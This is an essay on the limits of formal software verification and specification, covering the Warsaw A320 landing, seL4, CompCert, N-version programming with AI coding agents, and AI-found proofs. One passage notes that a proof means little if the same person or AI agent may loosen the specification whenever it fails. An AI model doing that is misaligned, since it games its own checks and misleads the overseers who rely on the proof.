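Compression is close to an ideal case for formal specification. In slides titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) presents an AI-written translation of the compression library zlib and a machine-checked theorem that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte and any compression level. The theorem takes only a few lines and covers a whole library. But a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, because the theorem does not require the output to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. The translation also passed a test suite, and tests like these have to cover what the theorem leaves out.

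A written standard helps in specifying a parser, as in 3DGen, but only if people follow it. PDF has a well-maintained standard, yet Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format without reaching a specification that people could agree on. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so each reader tries to repair malformed documents in a slightly different way. Galois found that most documents in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid.

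An existing program can also serve as the specification. If a company translates an old program into a safer language, it can require the new version to give the same output for every input. Nobody then has to write down what the old program does, but the new one must reproduce its bugs unless someone lists them as exceptions.

Galois observes that the systems people have successfully verified, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system kernels, share several features. Their purpose has a simple mathematical description, a clear boundary separates the system from everything outside it, users and designers agree on what should happen at that boundary, and the description changes little as the system evolves. Web browsers and word processors mostly lack these features.

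A pleasant interface is hard to specify because whether it is pleasant depends on how people react to it. A designer can require buttons of a certain size and a response within a tenth of a second, but an interface can meet both requirements and still be horrible to use.

Fair decisions are difficult to specify for a different reason: people can state exact rules for fairness and still disagree about which one is right. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns more than 30,000 a year, and 60% of one group earn that much but only 40% of another. The bank applies the same income rule to everyone but approves the two groups at different rates. "The same rule for everyone" and "the same approval rate for each group" could each be written in a line of formal notation. The bank can't satisfy both with an income threshold, and no one can prove which it should choose.

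### Is a detailed specification already code?

Writing a specification may be no easier than programming if it has to settle every detail, as Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification with it and invited people to have an AI build their own version. The specification is a sixth as long as the program, and Gonzalez points out that much of it is effectively code. It lists database fields and gives the exact formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task. When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it, the result had several bugs and then got stuck on a request to create an empty repository. One attempt with an AI system from early 2026 is weak evidence about what AI can build, but her observation about the specification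 doesn't depend on that attempt.

A reply, *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, argues that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, while a program is just one way of doing the task. For example, JavaScript's rule for sorting lets browsers use any method that is stable. According to the reply, a specification is detailed enough once the person who asked would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it.

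Gonzalez is right in the sense that an exact, checkable specification is already a program, because a computer can try every possible output until one passes. Such a program is usually extremely slow. The specification leaves out the fast method, so it is much shorter than the finished program when that method makes up most of the code. This is true of sorting and compression. A former writer of formal specifications, commenting in a forum discussion of *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), said it is also true of file systems. From outside, a file system stores long strings of bytes and gives them back, while the code deals with disk blocks and allocation. The commenter added that specifications get harder as more of a system's workings become visible from outside.

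The same reasoning limits how short a specification can be. Adding a few lines of trial-and-error search turns a checkable specification that fixes every output into a program, so the specification cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the task. If the behaviour consists mainly of separate decisions, such as time zones or the fields in Symphony's database, the specification has to record them all and is therefore not much shorter than the program. *The Specification Spectrum* goes further and argues that, for a messy application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, though it offers no measurements.

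People can shorten a specification by leaving open the decisions they don't care about. The reply to Gonzalez gives the example of a miles-to-kilometres converter, which might multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. For 100 miles, multiplying by 1.6 gives an answer about 930 metres too short. A driver planning a trip could leave that choice to the programmer, but a surveyor would have to specify it.

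## What a proof of correctness leaves unproved

A postcondition describes a program's output, but people usually buy software for its effects outside the computer. Someone who orders a lift controller cares where the lift stops, not which signals the controller sends to the motor. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) calls the computer and its program "the machine" and the relevant part of the world "the environment". A requirement is a condition on the environment, such as that the lift's doors never open between floors. A specification is narrower and tells a programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about lifts.

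Jackson and Pamela Zave, another researcher on software requirements, worked out how the two fit together. Zave sums up their view by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Their test is D, S ⊢ R, which means that the requirement R follows logically from the domain assumptions D and the specification S together. Domain assumptions are facts about the environment that hold whatever the program does. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this test as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

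For the lift, S might require the controller to open the doors only when a sensor signals that the lift is level with a floor. R follows only if D includes the assumption that the sensor never gives this signal between floors. A proof about the controller's code can establish S, but people have to test and maintain the sensor. If D, S and R are written in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that R follows, but somebody still has to think of everything that belongs in D and find out whether it is true.

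### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) explains why the plane began braking late.

An airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, its ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift) and its thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can make a plane crash, so the A320's computers kept them locked until sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each by a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition,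 or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).

The requirement is that the reversers stay locked in the air and become available on the runway. The specification is that they unlock when both shock absorbers are compressed. To show that the specification meets the requirement, we have to assume that the shock absorbers are never both compressed in the air and always both compressed on the runway. At Warsaw, the first assumption held, but the second failed for nine seconds.

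The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but at that speed the wings still carried much of the plane's weight. The left shock absorber did not compress enough until the plane was 1,525 metres along. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, engaged about four seconds later. The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, and the plane left the runway at 72 knots.

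The computers did what their designers had specified. They released the spoilers and reversers when the left shock absorber compressed, and the spoilers were fully up two seconds later. A proof that the code met its specification would have been valid despite the accident.

The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. But the delay probably mattered a great deal, because at the rate the plane later slowed down, it would have needed roughly 1,800 to 2,000 metres to stop from its first touch, and it had 2,030. The commission asked Airbus to look into an emergency override. An override would replace the assumption about shock absorbers with the assumption that pilots would never use it by mistake in the air.

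### Programs, models and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had described this kind of failure eight years earlier. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm at an American early-warning radar station in Thule, Greenland. On 5 October 1960 the system there reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day.

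Smith distinguishes between a program, a model and the world. Designers cannot put the whole world into a computer, so they base the program on a model that leaves most things out. A traffic light may use a model in which anything waiting at the junction contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road. Cyclists have trouble at such lights because a bicycle contains too little metal.

A specification uses the same model as the program. Smith argued that a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions based on the same model agree, so computer scientists should call it "relative consistency" instead. He saw no reason to think that a proof about the 1960 system would have alerted anyone to the moon. Simulations have the same weakness because they are based on the model too. Using a system in the real world does test the model, but nobody could test a nuclear missile defence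 that way.

Smith also noticed that a system is easier to verify without human operators, because little can be proved about what people will do. But leaving them out can remove a safeguard, since people caught the mistake at Thule.

Smith, like Parnas, thought people could verify only programs of a few hundred lines, which is no longer true. His main argument doesn't depend on program length, but it is stronger for some tasks than for others. He thought warehouse stock was much easier to model than a negotiation. Engineers can also measure how well a model fits. For example, they can load a shock absorber and see when its switch closes, but they have to think of testing it in a banked landing with a strong tailwind.

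### What seL4 and CompCert prove

The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof assumes without proving: the specification, the model of the machine and its surroundings, and the proof checker. Two famous projects show what remains in the trusted base after years of careful work.

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. CompCert is a compiler that translates C into the assembly language of a particular processor. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proved that if CompCert produces a translation of a program whose behaviour the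 C language defines, the translation behaves as the original does. The theorem makes no promise that CompCert will produce a translation, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

| | seL4 in 2009 | CompCert in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | about 5,900 lines |
| Specification | 4,900 lines | about 4,200 lines describing the languages |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
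| Work | about 20 person-years | about 3 person-years |
| Trusted base, besides the specification and proof checker | C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware | parser, assembler, linker, tools that turn the verified text into a running compiler |

The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as its C code, and people had to get it right without a proof. The verification also improved the code by finding 144 defects in the C, in addition to the 16 that testing had found.

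The seL4 team later shrank its trusted base by extending the proof to the compiled machine code on one type of processor, so the C compiler no longer had to be trusted there. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends this approach because it also avoids the need for a separate model of every programming language. But someone still has to model the processor and, for ordinary applications, the operating system.

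Some proofs concern a copy of a program rather than the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. Applying the proofs to Python therefore means assuming that the copy and the original also agree on all the untested inputs. The work still led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt memory.

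### Where the bugs were

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs for a program differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

CompCert had bugs too, but they were outside the proof. Six were in an unverified part of the compiler, and CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of that part. Two more arose because the model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that the assembler rejected. The optimising stages in the middle, where the other compilers had many errors, produced no wrong code. After these repairs, testing for about six years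 of processor time found no program that CompCert translated wrongly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did something similar for programs that run on several machines at once, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three verified systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. For example, the proof for one database held only if the network never delivered a message twice. But the database sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that permits duplicates, and duplicates could leave its data inconsistent.

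None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate. People find these protocols the hardest part to get right, because messages can arrive in so many orders. Together with the CompCert results, this is the best evidence that verification works. It also shows that testing is still worthwhile at the edges of the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those edges, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

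Verification tools need tests of their own because a programmer who investigates a false alarm will find the fault in the tool, but nobody has a reason to look for an error the tool missed. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe searching for missed errors in Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has changed what a function does. They generated a random function, altered it slightly, and ran both versions to make sure they gave different results. Then they used Alive2 to compare the two. If it reported that the change was correct, it had a bug.

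### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that verification was "bound to fail". Nobody had verified a working system at the time. They argued that mathematicians do not trust a theorem just because it has a written proof, but because other mathematicians read the proof, put it in their own terms, use the theorem in their own work, and find mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. When an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology, neither could find an error in the other's long calculations. A third group's proof then supported the Americans.

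People do not give a proof about a program close attention, because it is long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof and concluded that "unless they can be read, understood, and refined, the verifications are worthless".

Because of proof checkers, this conclusion no longer holds. The four-colour theorem itself has had a machine-checked proof of about 60,000 lines since 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). De Millo and colleagues also expected an automatic verifier to return "NOT VERIFIED" for every real program, however often its author corrected it. But seL4 and CompCert showed that people could verify useful programs, and AI now does much of the work. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, likewise calls theorems about systems "shallow but broad", but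 sees little harm in a proof that people can't understand if the proof system is trustworthy.

Their objection to specifications has lasted better. It begins with Perlis's point about getting from the informal to the formal. They also argued that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if the two are independent, and that programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other. Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) reopened the debate because AI agents now write programs that people don't fully understand. Aktagon's summary of the essay (2026), published under the same title, gives Gavran's reply that people decide which one to change when a program and its specification conflict. That answers the objection as long as somebody does decide. If the same person or AI agent may loosen the specification whenever a proof fails, a successful proof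 means much less.

Social scrutiny therefore still matters for the specification, rather than for the proof. The specification of a company's billing system may have three readers, whereas thousands of mathematicians know the statement of the four-colour theorem. De Millo and colleagues point out that such specifications can also be peculiar, citing the French national railway's payroll, which involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

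They also worried that people who believe a program cannot fail will remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected none. Their choice counts against Aktagon's summary, which dismisses the general worry as assuming the worst about engineers. Some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found crashed servers whose protocols had been proved correct, which is a good reason to keep the safeguards.

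Safeguards of this kind, along with code review and testing, have also worked better than many advocates of proof expected. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, recalls that Hoare later asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions about software built without proofs had turned out false. Cook could ask the same question two decades later. According to Aktagon, Gavran accepts that verification is only one part of reliability and that verifying a whole system is rarely the best way to make it reliable.

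### Physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows what follows from a set of axioms. The axioms can describe an abstract machine that adds correctly by definition, but a real processor is a physical object, and only observation can show whether it behaves as they describe. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs on a physical computer.

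Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They complained, among other things, that he was attacking a claim nobody in the field made. Hoare, for example, had written in 1969 that even with proofs that the program, the compiler and the hardware design were correct, the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence.

Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument applies equally to every use of mathematics in engineering, and engineers still calculate the loads on bridges. How much his objection matters depends on how well the processor matches its description. Random faults in chips are rare, and engineers can measure how often they happen. Design flaws are more worrying because every copy of a chip shares them. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program work out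 the contents of protected memory from small differences in timing, even though the processors still calculated every result correctly. A proof about a kernel cannot rule out such a leak if its model of the processor leaves out timing.

### Saying what has been proved

Keles thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have verified. He doubts that complete correctness means much for the parts of a program closest to users, such as a screen layout. Anyone can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a claim about every input is much harder to judge, and a mistake in the trusted base can undermine it. For seL4 and CompCert, expert reviewers made sure that the properties were worth proving, and other researchers built on the results. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" a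 thousandfold, far more than such reviewers could read. He wants every claim to come with a list of what was proved, what wasn't, and what was taken on trust, as Anthropic and its partner Theorem provided with their 2026 proofs about open-source libraries.

More exact wording would also make missing assumptions easier to notice. If a pilot is told that the reversers unlock when each main landing gear carries at least 6.3 tonnes, rather than just that the landing software is verified, she might ask what happens if the plane touches down on one side first.

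## What people have to understand, and what they can leave to the machine

Software depends on three kinds of understanding, which different people can have. Understanding the target means knowing what people want, such as landing software that keeps the thrust reversers locked in the air and lets them work on any runway. A pilot who asks about touching down on one side understands the target, even if she knows nothing about programming. Understanding the method means knowing a way to get what people want, such as using the load on the landing gear to tell whether the plane is down. Understanding the program means knowing why the finished code works and how to change it safely.

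With AI, people can get working programs, and even proofs of famous conjectures, before anyone understands the method. It is less clear whether they can also do without understanding the finished program or what it is supposed to do.

### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that the hard part of software is working out the ideas behind a program, and that writing them down as code is comparatively easy. He distinguished essential difficulties, which belong to the problem, from accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. In a payroll system, deciding which rules to follow and how they interact is an essential difficulty, while getting the programming language's punctuation right is an accidental one.

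Better tools can remove only the accidental difficulties, so Brooks expected no tool to make programmers ten times as productive. A tenfold gain would require those difficulties to take up more than nine-tenths of programmers' effort. If deciding what to build takes 30% of a project's time, making everything else instant would make the project at most about 3.3 times as fast.

Brooks thought clients usually don't know what they want, or even which questions a specification has to answer. Even clients who ask for a new system that works like the old paper one don't want exactly that. He thought nobody could specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended prototypes, quickly built versions that perform the main tasks and ignore the exceptions, so that clients have something to react to.

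Nineteen years earlier, the AI pioneer Minsky (1967) had argued in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* that people don't need a precise idea before they can program it. He pointed out that a programming language's strict grammar doesn't make the content precise, any more than a rule that poems must have fourteen lines makes poets precise. Someone with a vague idea usually has a range of acceptable results in mind and is happy if the program produces any of them.

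One of his examples was Warren Teitelman's program for a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In the first version, the missionaries got eaten. Teitelman then typed in advice to reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on one of them. He had noticed that comparing the numbers alone would be wrong, because three cannibals on a bank with no missionaries outnumber them but endanger no one. This gap in the puzzle's rule is easy to miss until someone has to apply the rule to that position.

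People judging the output of AI have the same experience. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who graded text written by language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the text, but grading changed their criteria, which the researchers called "criteria drift". If the participants had written a formal specification at the start, a proof could have shown that a program met criteria they no longer held.

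### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Sometimes people know what they want, or how to do something, but cannot explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and observed that we know more than we can tell. In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's observation to explain which tasks had not been automated. Programmers could automate bookkeeping, which had explicit rules, but they struggled to automate tasks like cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or identifying a bird from a glimpse, because nobody could state the rules.

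Builders of expert systems faced this problem in the 1980s. An expert system combines a general program for drawing inferences with rules obtained from experts. A system for car repairs might have a rule that if the engine turns over but there is no spark, the ignition is probably at fault. But a mechanic who diagnoses a fault by its sound may not be able to state a rule for doing so. Brooks thought expert systems could pass on the best programmers' experience to beginners, but he also saw how hard it would be to find articulate experts who knew why they did things, and then to extract what they knew.

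The mechanic can't explain the method, but the target is clear because the car either starts after the repair or it doesn't. A training procedure can therefore learn from recorded faults and their causes without any written rules, as happened with image recognition. Tacit knowledge of a target is harder to replace. If an editor knows a good summary when she sees one but can't say why, only she can judge whether a program has learned her taste, and her taste may change as she grades.

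### Misunderstandings that people share

N-version programming is one way to guard against a programmer's mistakes. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

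Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

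Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment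 exposed ambiguities in it. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million further inputs. The students had reported spending an average of about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging. Brooks had found it hard to imagine that computers would ever write ordinary software from a statement of the problem, and he was wrong about that. But people had already corrected the agents' specification during the earlier experiment, which fits his view that much of the difficulty lies in specifying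 the software.

The agents' programs also tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of these failures concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that circle may be enormous when the points are almost in a line, even though they fit in one just wide enough to span them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for a smaller group of faults, where the wording allowed two ways of comparing angles. It seems wrong for the circle errors, because it is clear what it means for the points to fit, and the agents got the geometry wrong.

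Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting helped much less with the circles, because two programs built on the same misconception can outvote a correct one.

This matters for any check that relies on agreement. Knight and Leveson mention a proposal to test safety-critical software by writing it twice and treating an output as correct whenever the two programs agree. Such a test would catch a slip in one program, like typing *i* for *j* in a formula, but would miss a mistake that both programs contain because it comes naturally to any person or model attempting the task.

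### Understanding the finished program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change.

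Naur described a team that had written a good compiler. A second team, which wanted to adapt it for a slightly larger language and a different computer, received the code, full documentation and personal advice. In several important cases the second team proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original team spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but so many patches surrounded it that it no longer did any good.

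In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently. He believed a new team could never recover the theory from documentation alone and would usually do better to start again. Minsky had similarly predicted in 1967 that several programmers would independently add pieces of advice to the same large program until it worked better than before and none of them understood all of it. He added that it might also get worse, and that perhaps no one would be able to fix it.

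Naur's claim that documentation can never be enough now looks too strong. He argued that seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does is like recognising a face or a tune, and that no written criteria can capture such similarities. But trained models recognise faces without written criteria, so this argument doesn't show that only people can have a theory of a program. His other evidence was a couple of cases that he or people he knew had experienced.

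His argument about patches was stronger. A programmer can usually make a change in many ways that produce the right behaviour, but only some of them suit the program's structure. Tests and proofs of behaviour cannot show which ones do. An AI agent that passes every test may therefore still make the program harder to change later, as the second team nearly did.

People who let AI write their code may never form a theory of it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked for this effect in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

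The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The averages were about 50% for the AI group and 65% for the others, according to a chart in Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four of the 26 developers without AI did not finish the second task in time.

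The results varied with how people used the assistant:

| What participants did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

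These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious participants might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people learn over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write whole programs, because their users have even less reason to think about the code.

How much this loss matters depends on what else can check the program. If a proof or a thorough set of tests covers what people care about, they don't need to know why the code works. Shen and Tamkin worry more about high-stakes software that people debug and test before release. That checking adds little safety if the people doing it can't tell when code is wrong, and their AI group did worst at debugging.

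### Results that arrive before the explanation

Mathematics has some extreme examples of answers that people don't understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. They included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day Aaronson reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that people appeared to understand almost none of the 372 proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She described part of the proof as "some alien craziness" and said that nobody could read the paper without help from AI.

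Years earlier, the mathematician Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture exactly, and others had worked out what would follow if it were true. That was enough for one program to find a proof and another to check it. Trained models resemble machine-found proofs in that training can find a method that the designers did not have and may be unable to understand afterwards.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 in response to authors' use of AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The organisers feared that such authors would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions, and that the conference would receive a flood of papers. They limited each author to five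 submissions and made all submissions public, but STOC still listed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years.

STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it, but every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes and rule out an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its author can't explain it. That makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from one another, though the quality of a talk isn't a good test of whether a theorem is true.

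Universities have a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends a statement by theory faculty that urges departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them thoroughly, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could do the testing, though he suspects departments would feel uneasy about it.

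Outside universities, people may care much less about explanations. The mathematician Terence Tao has asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-designed cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a large clinical trial, if no human understood how AI had found it. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) reports the obvious reply that a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it. This reply is persuasive because the trial measures the effect patients want, and doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work. An explanation would still help researchers predict the treatment's effects on kinds of patients the trial had missed, or design the next drug.

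### Whether AI can also work out the target

Some mathematicians see choosing what to work on as the part of their work that remains. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics because the question turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to happen and decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. Brooks's argument similarly implies that if AI makes code almost effortless to produce, most of the remaining work in software is deciding what to build.

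But AI can also help people decide what they want. Brooks's limit on productivity assumed that tools would speed up only the expression of ideas, but he recommended building prototypes for uncertain clients, and AI can now do that quickly and cheaply. AI can also ask about cases a client has overlooked, as some tools already do with ambiguous requests. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when Bertram Raphael wrote a program that, in Minsky's description, was asked how many fingers John had and replied by asking how many fingers were on a hand. A model can infer people's preferences from what they have accepted or rejected, which may capture tastes they could never have explained.

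Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, though. A payroll clerk may have rounded overtime to the nearest quarter of an hour for years and want to stop. A model trained on her records would reproduce the old system, and Brooks said nobody wants exactly that. Questions from AI are most useful when the AI detects a gap that the client has missed. If both have the same misconception, as many students and agents did about angles and circles, the AI may never ask about it.

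Clients often have no preference for AI to infer, as Galois found when it asked its clients about unusual behaviour. AI can then ask the client to decide, or make a sensible choice itself, as programmers have always done with details. Making the choice itself is risky when the client would care about the result but doesn't know that a choice has been made.

People may also want different things. For a trial of a new cancer treatment, AI could ask thousands of patients how they weigh extra months of life against severe side effects, and might predict each patient's answer very well. The patients would still disagree, so somebody would have to decide what counts as success.

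## What computation rules out

Even when people agree on what counts as success and can state it exactly, a computer may not be able to achieve it. Some tasks, like playing perfect chess, take far too long to compute. And no general method can determine whether a program does what it should, even when the program runs in a fraction of a second.

### The determinant and the permanent

Suppose five people have to fill five jobs, and a table has a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 everywhere else. You can count the possible assignments by multiplying the five entries for each way of pairing people with jobs, then adding up the products. A product is 1 if everyone can do their job and 0 otherwise. The total is called the permanent of the table, and it is defined the same way for any square grid of numbers, or matrix. The determinant, which shows whether a set of equations has a unique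 solution, differs only in subtracting half of the products. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

The determinant of a 30 × 30 matrix is a sum of 30! products, about 2.7 × 10³². A machine that computed a billion of them a second would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years. Gaussian elimination is much faster. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a program can do this until every entry below the diagonal is 0. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. (Swapping two rows, which is sometimes necessary, flips the sign.) The method takes about n³/3 multiplications for an n × n matrix, or about 9,000 when n is 30.

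The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent. A 2 × 2 matrix of 1s has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 2. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves a row of 0s, and the permanent drops to 0.

The best general methods for the permanent are much slower. One of them, Ryser's formula, goes through every set of columns, adds up each row's entries in those columns, and multiplies the row totals. It then adds or subtracts the product, depending on the number of columns in the set. For the 2 × 2 matrix this gives (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which simplifies to ad + bc. The formula takes about n × 2ⁿ steps for an n × n matrix, or 32 billion for a 30 × 30 matrix, according to *Optimizing and benchmarking the computation of the permanent of general matrices* (Masschelein, Richer and Ayers, 2025).

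*Fast computation of permanents over F₃ via F₂ arithmetic* (2024) reports that a program using Ryser's formula took about 2.5 hours on a desktop computer to compute the permanent of a 36 × 36 matrix, and estimates that a 50 × 50 matrix would take 7.3 years of processor time. The first and last times below are extrapolated from those figures.

| Size of matrix | Multiplications for the determinant | Time for the permanent |
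|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 9,000 | about 2 minutes |
| 36 × 36 | 16,000 | 2.5 hours |
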